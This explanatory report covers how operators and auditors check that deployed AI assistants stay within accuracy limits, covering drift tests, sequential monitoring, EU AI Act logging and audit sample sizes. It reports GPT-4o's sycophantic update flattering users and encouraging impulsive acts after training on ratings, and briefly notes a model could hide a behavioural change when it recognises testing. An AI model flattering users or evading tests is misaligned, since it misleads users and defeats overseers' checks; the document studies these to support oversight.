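In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

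OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the routine measurements before launch were favourable. Offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the new version based on the users' positive response.

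The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

User approval was a poor measure of this fault because people often like agreement. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the problem. Once an operator trains a model on ratings, good ratings are weaker evidence that it works well, because the model may have learned to get them in ways the operator didn't intend. The agency would face the same difficulty if it adjusted its assistant to raise satisfaction scores and then cited those scores as evidence of accuracy, since claimants probably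 prefer to hear that they're entitled to what they claim.

The episode also shows that a version label can stay the same while the system changes. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with a new system prompt, and then the old model again. A log containing only the product's name would not have recorded any of these changes. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes described the changes in too little detail.

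### Anthropic's degraded responses

Three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault, from 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, and could make the system ignore the most probable next word. Anthropic exposed this fault when it removed an earlier workaround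 that had hidden it.

Anthropic usually checked Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These didn't detect the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

Users noticed the problem first, but their reports weren't enough to identify it quickly. In early August Anthropic could hardly distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic deployed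 a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists measures against all three faults by 12 September.

An average can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose the agency's assistant normally gets 0.9% of answers wrong, and misrouting raises this to 10% for the answers it affects. If misrouting affects 0.8% of answers, the overall error rate rises only to about 0.97%, which is still within the limit. If it affects 16% of answers for a whole month, the rate rises to about 2.4%. An operator that measured the error rate separately for each group of servers could find the fault even when it affected only 0.8% of answers, provided its logs recorded which server gave each answer.

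The share of answers affected can also understate how many people are affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. A limit on the share of wrong answers doesn't prevent the same people from getting them repeatedly.

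Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which should help detect faults of this kind. But user reports will probably help a benefits agency less than they helped Anthropic, because a claimant can recognise Thai characters in an English answer but not last year's savings limit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

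*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the system goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't require any system to record whether its outputs were correct.

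Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out that providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's compliance documentation, lists the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. A public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so the agency could have both sets of duties.

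Article 72 is more relevant to operating thresholds because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after release (European Commission, *Article 72*). Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, but the article sets no maximum error rate.

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they are now:

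| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Logging and log retention, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and log retention, for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |

The amendment didn't postpone Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026. Article 72's practical effect is uncertain for now because the EU did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It is hard to see which providers a regulator could hold to Article 72 before December 2027.

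The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the agency's assistant counted as a high-risk use under Annex III, it could have until that 2030 deadline if it was in service before 2 December 2027 and its design stayed much the same. An assistant launched after 2 December 2027 would have to comply from the start.

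Technical standards could eventually give operators more precise instructions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. They had published one harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk systems, and the others were still in development.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may be too short for checking a monthly limit across a full year. If an operator deletes its logs as soon as the minimum allows, an auditor who starts work on the annual figures the following January could regrade answers only from the second half of the year. An operator that wants assurance on the full year has to keep its records for longer or have the auditor take samples during the year.

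## How is drift detected, and when does it mean that a threshold has been crossed?

Operators detect drift by comparing recent data with data from a reference period and raising an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Inputs are the easiest data to compare because the log already contains them. But a change in inputs may not affect the error rate, which can also rise when the inputs look the same. To show that a system has crossed a limit on wrong answers, an operator needs graded answers and a statistical test that stays valid however often the operator checks the results.

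*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on monitoring and auditing deployed AI and found many proposed designs but fewer tests under realistic production conditions. Research on drift detection has a similar weakness, because most experiments replay a stored dataset and add drift artificially.

### Comparing the inputs

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. A bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime it checks whether its customers still resemble the people whose data it used to build the model. An analyst sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's current share,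 p, with its share in the reference period, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose a factory closes and the hypothetical benefits agency's assistant gets many more questions about redundancy.

| Topic | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 60% | 54% | 0.006 |
| Eligibility | 39% | 34% | 0.007 |
| Redundancy | 1% | 12% | 0.273 |

The total PSI is 0.29. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot. The result depends heavily on the grouping. If the agency had counted redundancy questions under eligibility, the PSI would have been 0.015 and nobody would have noticed the change.

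The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no groups, but it handles only one numerical variable at a time, such as the length of a question. F(x) is the share of questions with at most x words, and the test uses the largest gap between the two periods:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

With 1,000 questions from each period, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, but with a million from each, a gap of 0.2 points is enough, so almost any trivial change gets flagged. To address this, Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change, not only its significance. They also concede that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

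Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts, after software has converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If k is a measure of similarity, X and X′ are random questions from the reference period, and Y and Y′ are random recent ones, then:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 × E[k(X, Y)]

This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. It is zero if the two periods have the same distribution. To find out whether a positive value could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the questions between the two sets many times and recalculates the value each time. MMD misses changes that the similarity measure ignores. For example, a measure that treats "I have £6,000 in savings" and "I have £12,000 in savings" as nearly identical could miss a change that matters a great deal to a benefits agency.

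All three methods assume that the reference period is a fair comparison. If the agency compares January with August, it may detect only seasonal differences.

Input monitoring works at scale. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system in a live service with hundreds of millions of users. To meet privacy rules, the system compares structured descriptions of queries instead of their text. Some features of these descriptions carry information about user satisfaction, but the researchers leave the link to quality metrics for future work.

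### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The redundancy questions might be easier than the others. If the assistant gets 0.5% of them wrong and 0.9% of the others, the change in topics lowers its overall error rate from about 0.90% to 0.85%. In that case, the service has improved slightly even though the population stability index (PSI) indicates a large change.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending. A credit model classifies people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everyone's file. The model then rates customers as riskier, although their actual risk hasn't changed.

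In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) created a harmless shift in US medical spending data. For each case, their model predicted a range that was supposed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they changed the mix of people. The ranges still met the 90% target, but a standard drift monitor raised an alarm. Their own monitor, which first adjusted for the new mix, did not.

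Harm without input drift is more dangerous. If the savings limit rises on 1 April, claimants may ask the same questions as on 31 March, so the PSI, D and MMD stay near zero. But if 3% of questions depend on the savings limit and the assistant now gets half of those wrong, its error rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points. No input test can detect this, however refined, because only the correct answers have changed.

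Prinster and colleagues therefore run two monitors side by side, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses the true outcomes. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The agency could do the same, but it would need experts to supply the right answers.

### Estimating accuracy without new grades

Label-free methods estimate current accuracy from old graded answers and new ungraded ones. Importance weighting is the simplest. It gives each old answer a weight equal to how common that kind of question is now, divided by how common it was before. In the earlier disability example, the assistant got 10% of those questions wrong and 0.4% of the rest. If their share of the traffic rises from 5% to 10%:

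estimated error rate = 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0.4% = 1.36%

The estimate was 0.88% before the change. The agency now has good reason to think it is over its 1% limit, without having graded any new answers. The method assumes that the assistant is as accurate on each kind of question as it used to be. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the underlying assumption, that P(y | X) is unchanged, as common among performance estimation methods. This assumption fails on 1 April. Importance weighting also fails for a new topic, because there are no old graded answers to reweight.

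A second approach estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. If the model gives each answer a probability of being right, the estimated error rate is the average of one minus that probability. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) warns that deep learning models are often overconfident, especially when some classes are much rarer than others. The paper's tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence separately for each class. But an assistant with an outdated savings limit in its database would probably be as confident on 2 April as it was in March, so its estimated error rate would not rise.

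A third approach trains a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) track the share of cases whose predicted error is above a cut-off, because separating high-error cases from low-error ones is easier than predicting the exact size of an error. They tested this on US census data, using models trained on one state's 2014 data to predict incomes in other states and years. The method caught 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Its protection against false alarms may fail if the second model mistakes more low-error cases for high-error ones than it did during calibration.

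An operator with a small grading budget could combine estimation with grading. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual drift by linking successive batches of data, then requests labels for the examples that add most to the uncertainty. For the agency, an estimate made without labels is weak evidence of either a breach or compliance, but an estimate above 1% is a good reason to grade more answers.

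### Control charts and CUSUM

Graded answers let the agency monitor errors directly. Suppose its experts grade 100 random answers a day. A control chart compares each day's error rate with an upper limit, usually three standard deviations above the expected rate p, where n is the number of answers graded:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 1% and n = 100, the upper limit is just under 4%, so four wrong answers in a day raise an alarm. At a true error rate of 1%, this happens by chance about once every 54 days. At 2%, the alarm takes about seven days on average.

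The chart treats every day separately. Three wrong answers a day for a week would never trigger it, although they suggest an error rate of 3%. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence across days. After each graded answer, the operator updates a score S:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ℓ)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at a 2% error rate than at 1%. A wrong answer adds 0.693 to the score and a right one subtracts about 0.010. The score can't fall below zero, so months of good performance can't offset a later decline.

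With an alarm at a score of about 3, CUSUM takes about 590 graded answers, or six days, to detect a doubling of the error rate, and it raises a false alarm about every 7,000 answers, or 70 days. On the same data, it detects the doubling sooner than the daily chart and raises fewer false alarms. Both methods assume a random sample of independent answers. False alarms become more common if, for instance, a faulty server produces wrong answers in clusters and the sample includes whole conversations. Both methods will also raise a false alarm eventually, even if the error rate never goes above 1%.

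### The problem with checking every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate for one check. If the agency runs a separate test on new data every day for 30 days and nothing has changed:

chance of no false alarm = 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

An agency that tests for drift every day at the 5% significance level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. It could divide the 5% by 30 and test at about 0.17% each day, but it would have to fix the number of checks in advance.

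Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often drift tests raise false alarms when one language model grades another's output. A common practice is to rerun a standard test on a rolling window of recent scores whenever a new score arrives. In simulated runs with no drift, this raised false alarms in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant answers, and in 67% of runs on a dataset of summaries. A sequential test raised them in 3% of the HelpSteer2 runs.

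A sequential test stays valid however often the operator checks it. The simplest version for the agency compares two hypotheses, an error rate of 1% and an error rate of 2%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every graded answer:

- A wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.99.

If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets, which statisticians call a martingale. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets will, on average, have no more than £1 when she stops. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, she could stop there and have more than £1 on average, which is impossible. The agency can therefore raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the error rate stays at or below 1%, the chance of this ever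 happening is at most 5%.

This result, Ville's inequality (1939), gives an alarm level of 1/α for a false-alarm chance of α. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a more general form to evaluate language models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes using a similar ratio to monitor a single answer as the model produces it. That method's guarantee is weaker when researchers have to estimate the two hypotheses from calibration data.

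To find how quickly the agency's test detects a doubling, take logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. At a true error rate of 2%:

average growth per answer = 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.003914

answers needed = ln 20 ÷ 0.003914 ≈ 765

The true average is a little over 800, because the last wrong answer usually takes the ratio past 20. Grading 765 answers at 100 a day takes nearly eight days. By then the assistant has given the public about 5,000 wrong answers, twice as many as it would have at the limit. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, detection also takes about 130 hours of work.

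### False alarms and delay

A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but makes the operator wait longer for a real one.

| Alarm ratio | Maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm | Graded answers needed to detect a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 590 |
| 20 | 5% | 765 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,180 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,770 |

Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% adds about 50% to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay much more. With the alarm set at 20 and a test designed for the new rate, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 230 graded answers, while detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 2,700. For the severe-harm limit, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 dangerous answers per million would take about 775,000 graded answers, which is most of a month's output.

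Detection also takes longer when the error rate doubles later in the test. The 765 figure assumes that it doubles just as the test starts. While the rate is still 1%, the ratio tends to shrink, and after 1,000 graded answers it has typically fallen to about 1/23. If the rate doubles at that point, detection takes about 1,560 more answers. If it doubles after 3,000 answers, detection takes about 3,160 more.

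CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero, but it gives up the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the guarantee by dividing the gambler's £1 into many small stakes that start betting at different times. A stake that starts just after the change has lost nothing beforehand, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

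Liu and colleagues also proved that some growth is unavoidable. For a monitor with a lasting false-alarm guarantee, the delay for some changes between times t and 2t must be at least of the order of

ln(t ÷ α) ÷ KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per observation after the change. In the agency's test it is the 0.003914 calculated above.

CUSUM seems the better choice for finding and fixing faults, since a false alarm every couple of months requires only some extra grading. The sequential test is more suitable for telling the public or a regulator that the agency broke its limit, because it keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5%.

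### Conformal monitors

The agency's test requires two specific error rates. Conformal monitors instead rank each new score among scores from a reference dataset. If nothing has changed, every rank is about equally likely, so a run of unusually high ranks is evidence of drift. The monitor bets that such runs will continue. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that the reference data should stay fixed because adding observations from after a change makes later ones look normal.

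Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. It took a median of 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier conformal method, and both kept false alarms below 5%. The score measured the image classifier's uncertainty, not whether its label was correct, so an alarm showed that the images had changed but didn't show that the classifier was making more mistakes.

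Prinster and colleagues monitored the size of prediction errors, which requires knowing the true outcomes. They changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. On average, conformal monitors took 115 to 192 cases to detect the change, while an earlier method that tracked the failure rate directly took 475 to 813.

The conformal monitor is probably faster partly because its task is easier. It can react to any change in the pattern of errors, whereas a test of the failure rate can't raise an alarm until failures become too common. The faster alarm is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show that the assistant's failure rate has passed 1%.

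### Drift in language-model systems

A system built on a language model has more parts that can drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal rules. If another language model grades the answers, it can also change, and an apparent fall in quality may only mean that the grader has become stricter.

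Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly regrade a fixed set of examples that humans have also graded. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so if their scores change, the grader has changed. Li tested this in simulated runs of 1,200 items, replacing the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. With 200 fixed examples, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. With only 50 examples, regraded less often, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each.

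Li also tested whether the method could detect a real fall in quality by making the answers worse in a single topic. The method detected the change in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on the summaries. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic, which is another reason for the agency to monitor disability questions separately.

The agency could keep 200 expert-graded answers for this purpose. It would have to store the benefit rules that applied to each answer. Otherwise, a change in the law would make the old grades wrong, and the grader would appear to be at fault.

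A model grader can also make scarce expert grades more informative. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to label a large number of cases, then correct the result with a small sample that has true labels. In its simplest form:

estimate = model's rate on ungraded answers + (true rate − model's rate) on graded answers

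Suppose the model grader flags 1.8% of the answers that experts haven't graded. In a sample of 1,000 that both have graded, experts find 9 wrong answers and the model grader flags 17. The estimated error rate is 1.8% + 0.9% − 1.7% = 1.0%. A poor model grader makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The improvement is modest, and both alarms came over 200 steps after the error rate passed the limit. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no true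 labels never raised an alarm during the experiment, although the error rate had passed its limit.

### When an alarm means a breach

An alarm from the sequential test is strong evidence that the error rate was above 1% some of the time, but the agency's limit applies to the rate over a calendar month. If the assistant gets 0.6% of answers wrong for 20 days and 1.6% for the next ten, the monthly rate is about 0.93%. An alarm during those ten days would be correct, and the agency would still have stayed within its limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this mismatch by testing the average error rate since monitoring began. The agency could do the same with its fixed 1% limit and restart the calculation each month.

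Repairs complicate the comparison further. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators act quickly on its results. If the agency fixes the assistant after an alarm, later answers come from a changed system, so the agency should start a new test for the repaired version. Wrong answers from before the repair still count towards the month's figure.

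The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a test for changes in a model's behaviour. When the test finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. Most monitors would be more useful if they did this. The test can still fail to detect a change, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide the change.

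The agency's sequential test usually misses error rates just above the 1% limit. Because it compares 1% with 2%, its likelihood ratio tends to grow only when the true error rate is above about 1.44%. At a steady 1.2%, the assistant would give 2,000 more wrong answers a month than the limit allows, and the test would usually never raise an alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the error rate stayed within the limit. To show that, the operator has to estimate the month's error rate from a sample large enough to distinguish 1.2% from 1%.

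## How many records must an auditor sample, and how are they chosen?

To show with 95% confidence that an AI system gets at most 1% of its answers wrong, an auditor has to grade at least 299 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. A test that allows a few errors needs more answers, often 1,000 to 2,000. The number hardly depends on how many answers the system gave, but it rises steeply as the limit gets stricter. A limit of 1 error in 100,000 answers requires about 299,600 graded answers. These figures assume that the auditor samples from a complete record.

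### The terms in ISA 530

An auditor of an AI system has to borrow sampling terms from International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which covers audits of financial statements. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) defines audit sampling as testing less than 100% of a population, with every item having a chance of selection, to give the auditor a reasonable basis for conclusions about the whole population. Sampling is statistical if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results.

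Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor draws a different conclusion from a sample than they would from examining every item. An auditor might pass the hypothetical benefits agency when its assistant got 1.4% of answers wrong, or fail it when the rate was 0.5%. Auditors worry more about a wrongful pass because it can lead to a wrong opinion, while a wrongful failure usually just causes extra work.

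Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as failing to recognise an error. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this risk. If the auditor's graders overlook one in five wrong answers, finding no errors in 299 answers shows only that the error rate is below 1.25%.

The tolerable deviation rate is the highest failure rate in the population that the auditor can accept. In accounting, a deviation is a failure to follow a prescribed control.

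| Term | In a financial audit | For the agency's accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every invoice paid in the year | All one million answers in March, on every channel |
| Sampling unit | One invoice | One answer |
| Deviation | An invoice that nobody approved | A materially wrong answer |
| Tolerable deviation rate | Often 5% or 10% | 1% |

The auditor could also sample conversations or users, but this would change what the error rate means. Suppose the million answers come from 200,000 conversations of five answers each, and 10,000 answers are wrong. If each wrong answer is in a different conversation, 5% of conversations contain an error. If the errors fill whole conversations, only 1% do. A rate per user would show whether the same people keep getting bad answers, but it requires linking each person's conversations in the log, which an anonymous service may be unable to do.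 The agency's limit applies to answers, so the auditor has to estimate the rate per answer.

### Checking that the log is complete

Because a sample from the log can't reveal unlogged answers, ISA 530 requires evidence that the population is complete, and the auditor has to get it from outside the log. In an accounting example from GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), the auditor looks for unrecorded sales by picking shipments from the shipping log and checking for them in the revenue records.

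For the agency, the vendor's billing records could take the place of the shipping log. Suppose the agency's log contains 1,000,000 answers for March, but the vendor charged for 1,012,000. The agency shows that 9,000 of the extra answers were automatic retries that no user saw and 2,000 were staff tests, which leaves 1,000 unexplained. If all of those were wrong answers to the public, they would make up a tenth of the errors allowed for the month. A cautious auditor could count them as wrong and require the error rate among the logged answers to stay below about 0.9%, which raises the minimum sample from 299 to about 330.

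The auditor should match individual request identifiers as well as totals, because 5,000 duplicate entries could hide 5,000 missing telephone answers. Software can do this for every request, though the vendor's records may need preparation first because one answer can involve several model calls. A count from the agency's web server would be weaker evidence because the same fault could affect both the count and the log.

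The auditor usually works from an export of the log, and exporting can also lose records. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which compared the methods of seven large UK audit firms, found that some audit teams confused testing whether a client's report was reliable with testing the amounts in it. Someone auditing an AI system could make a similar mistake by carefully grading the exported answers without checking whether the export left out a channel.

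### The smallest possible sample

Let p be the true error rate. A randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − p, so n randomly chosen answers are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this probability to be no more than a chosen risk, such as 5%, when the error rate is at the limit:

(1 − rate)ⁿ = risk

n = ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

For the accuracy limit, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) is about 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

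| Limit | Answers needed at 90% confidence | Answers needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 230,300 | About 299,600 |

At 95% confidence, the required sample size is about 3 divided by the limit. The formula doesn't include population size. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's version of the standard, describes its effect on sample size as negligible for large populations, so 299 answers would be enough for either one million or a hundred million. But each claim needs its own sample. If the agency makes the same promise about disability questions, the auditor has to grade 299 answers on that topic, including any already in the main sample.

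Engineers use the same calculation when each test of a physical product is expensive. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that sorts cases into two classes, and warns that the result can be too optimistic if someone chooses the software's operating point after seeing the test results. Suppose the agency tested ten versions of its assistant, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, on separate samples and reported only the best result. Each version would have a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.

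### Why financial auditors use smaller samples

Samples in financial audits can be much smaller than 299. For a control that operates more often than weekly, GAO allows a sample of 45 if the auditor expects no deviations. Finding none gives 90% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. The firms in the FRC's review tested between 10 and 60 items for controls that operate several times a day. If the agency's auditor graded 45 answers and allowed no errors, an assistant with a 2% error rate, twice the limit, would pass 40% of the time.

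Financial auditors can work with small samples partly because they also have other evidence. The FRC found that firms typically want 90–95% confidence for the most serious risks and 33–50% for low ones, and that many attribute part of that confidence to other procedures. In its illustration, an auditor who wants 90% confidence gets 60% from testing controls and 30% from a sample.

Adding the confidence percentages from the controls and the sample appears to overstate the total. The audit risk model multiplies the risks instead, so controls that leave a 40% risk and a sample that leaves a 70% risk give a combined risk of 28%, or 72% confidence rather than 90%. To reach 90%, the sample would have to provide 75% confidence. For the agency's 1% limit, the auditor would then have to grade 138 answers instead of 36.

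### The cost of allowing no errors

The 299-answer test rarely passes a bad system, but it also fails many good ones. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, its chance of passing with no errors is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. Even an assistant with a 0.1% error rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Allowing some errors makes the test fairer to the operator, but it requires a larger sample. Under every plan in the next table, a system with a 1% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

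| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

If each answer takes an expert ten minutes, the smallest plan takes about 50 hours and the largest about 280. Most firms in the FRC's review assume no deviations when they plan control tests, which makes sense for a control that should never fail. A language model will get some answers wrong, so it will probably fail a test that allows no errors. The sample must be much larger when the error rate is close to the operator's limit. An assistant with a 0.9% error rate would need a sample of about 59,000 answers to have an 80% chance of passing.

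The observed error rate can also mislead. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that neither finding a failure nor failing to find one establishes whether a program meets a numerical limit. Establishing that requires a bound on the uncertainty. If two of 473 answers are wrong, the observed rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. In a sample of 299 answers, the auditor would need to find at least seven errors to show with 95% confidence that the agency broke its limit. One to six errors would show neither compliance nor a breach.

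If an auditor finds one error in 299 answers, then grades another 174 and uses the 473-answer plan, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. GAO tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and then evaluate it with the ordinary tables. An auditor who wants the option of continuing should plan for it in advance, for example by using a sequential test.

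### Choosing the answers

The simplest method is to have software select records at random from an electronic log. Systematic selection takes records at a fixed interval from a random starting point. For the agency, taking every 3,340th answer would give a sample of about 299. But if every conversation had exactly five answers and the log kept them in order, the auditor would always pick the same position in the conversation, because 3,340 is a multiple of five. A sample of only opening answers could easily miss errors that appear after several follow-up questions.

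In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a structured method while trying to avoid bias, perhaps by scrolling through the log and clicking on entries. ISA 530 doesn't allow this for statistical sampling. The FRC found audit files that described a sample as random when the team had chosen it haphazardly. In block selection, the auditor takes consecutive items, such as every answer from one morning. Such a sample rarely supports conclusions about the rest of the month.

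The auditor should draw the sample after the month ends and without the agency's help, so that nobody can give the chosen answers special treatment. If a chosen record is a staff test, the auditor can replace it with another random answer, because the accuracy limit doesn't apply to staff tests. If the text of a chosen answer is lost and no other evidence shows what it said, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count it as a deviation, and one deviation is enough to fail the test under the 299-answer plan.

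The agency may also argue that a wrong answer was a one-off and shouldn't count. Under the standard, the auditor can accept this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must do more work to become highly certain that the error isn't representative of the population. An error caused by a bug wouldn't qualify, even if the agency has since fixed the bug, because it could have affected other answers in March.

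### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample of 299 answers would contain only about 15 on disability payments, because they make up 5% of the traffic. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose the auditor grades 300 disability answers and finds 30 wrong, then grades 500 others and finds 2 wrong. Overall, 32 of the 800 graded answers are wrong, or 4%, but this greatly overstates the assistant's error rate because the sample contains so many disability answers. The auditor has to weight each stratum by its share of the population:

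0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.88%

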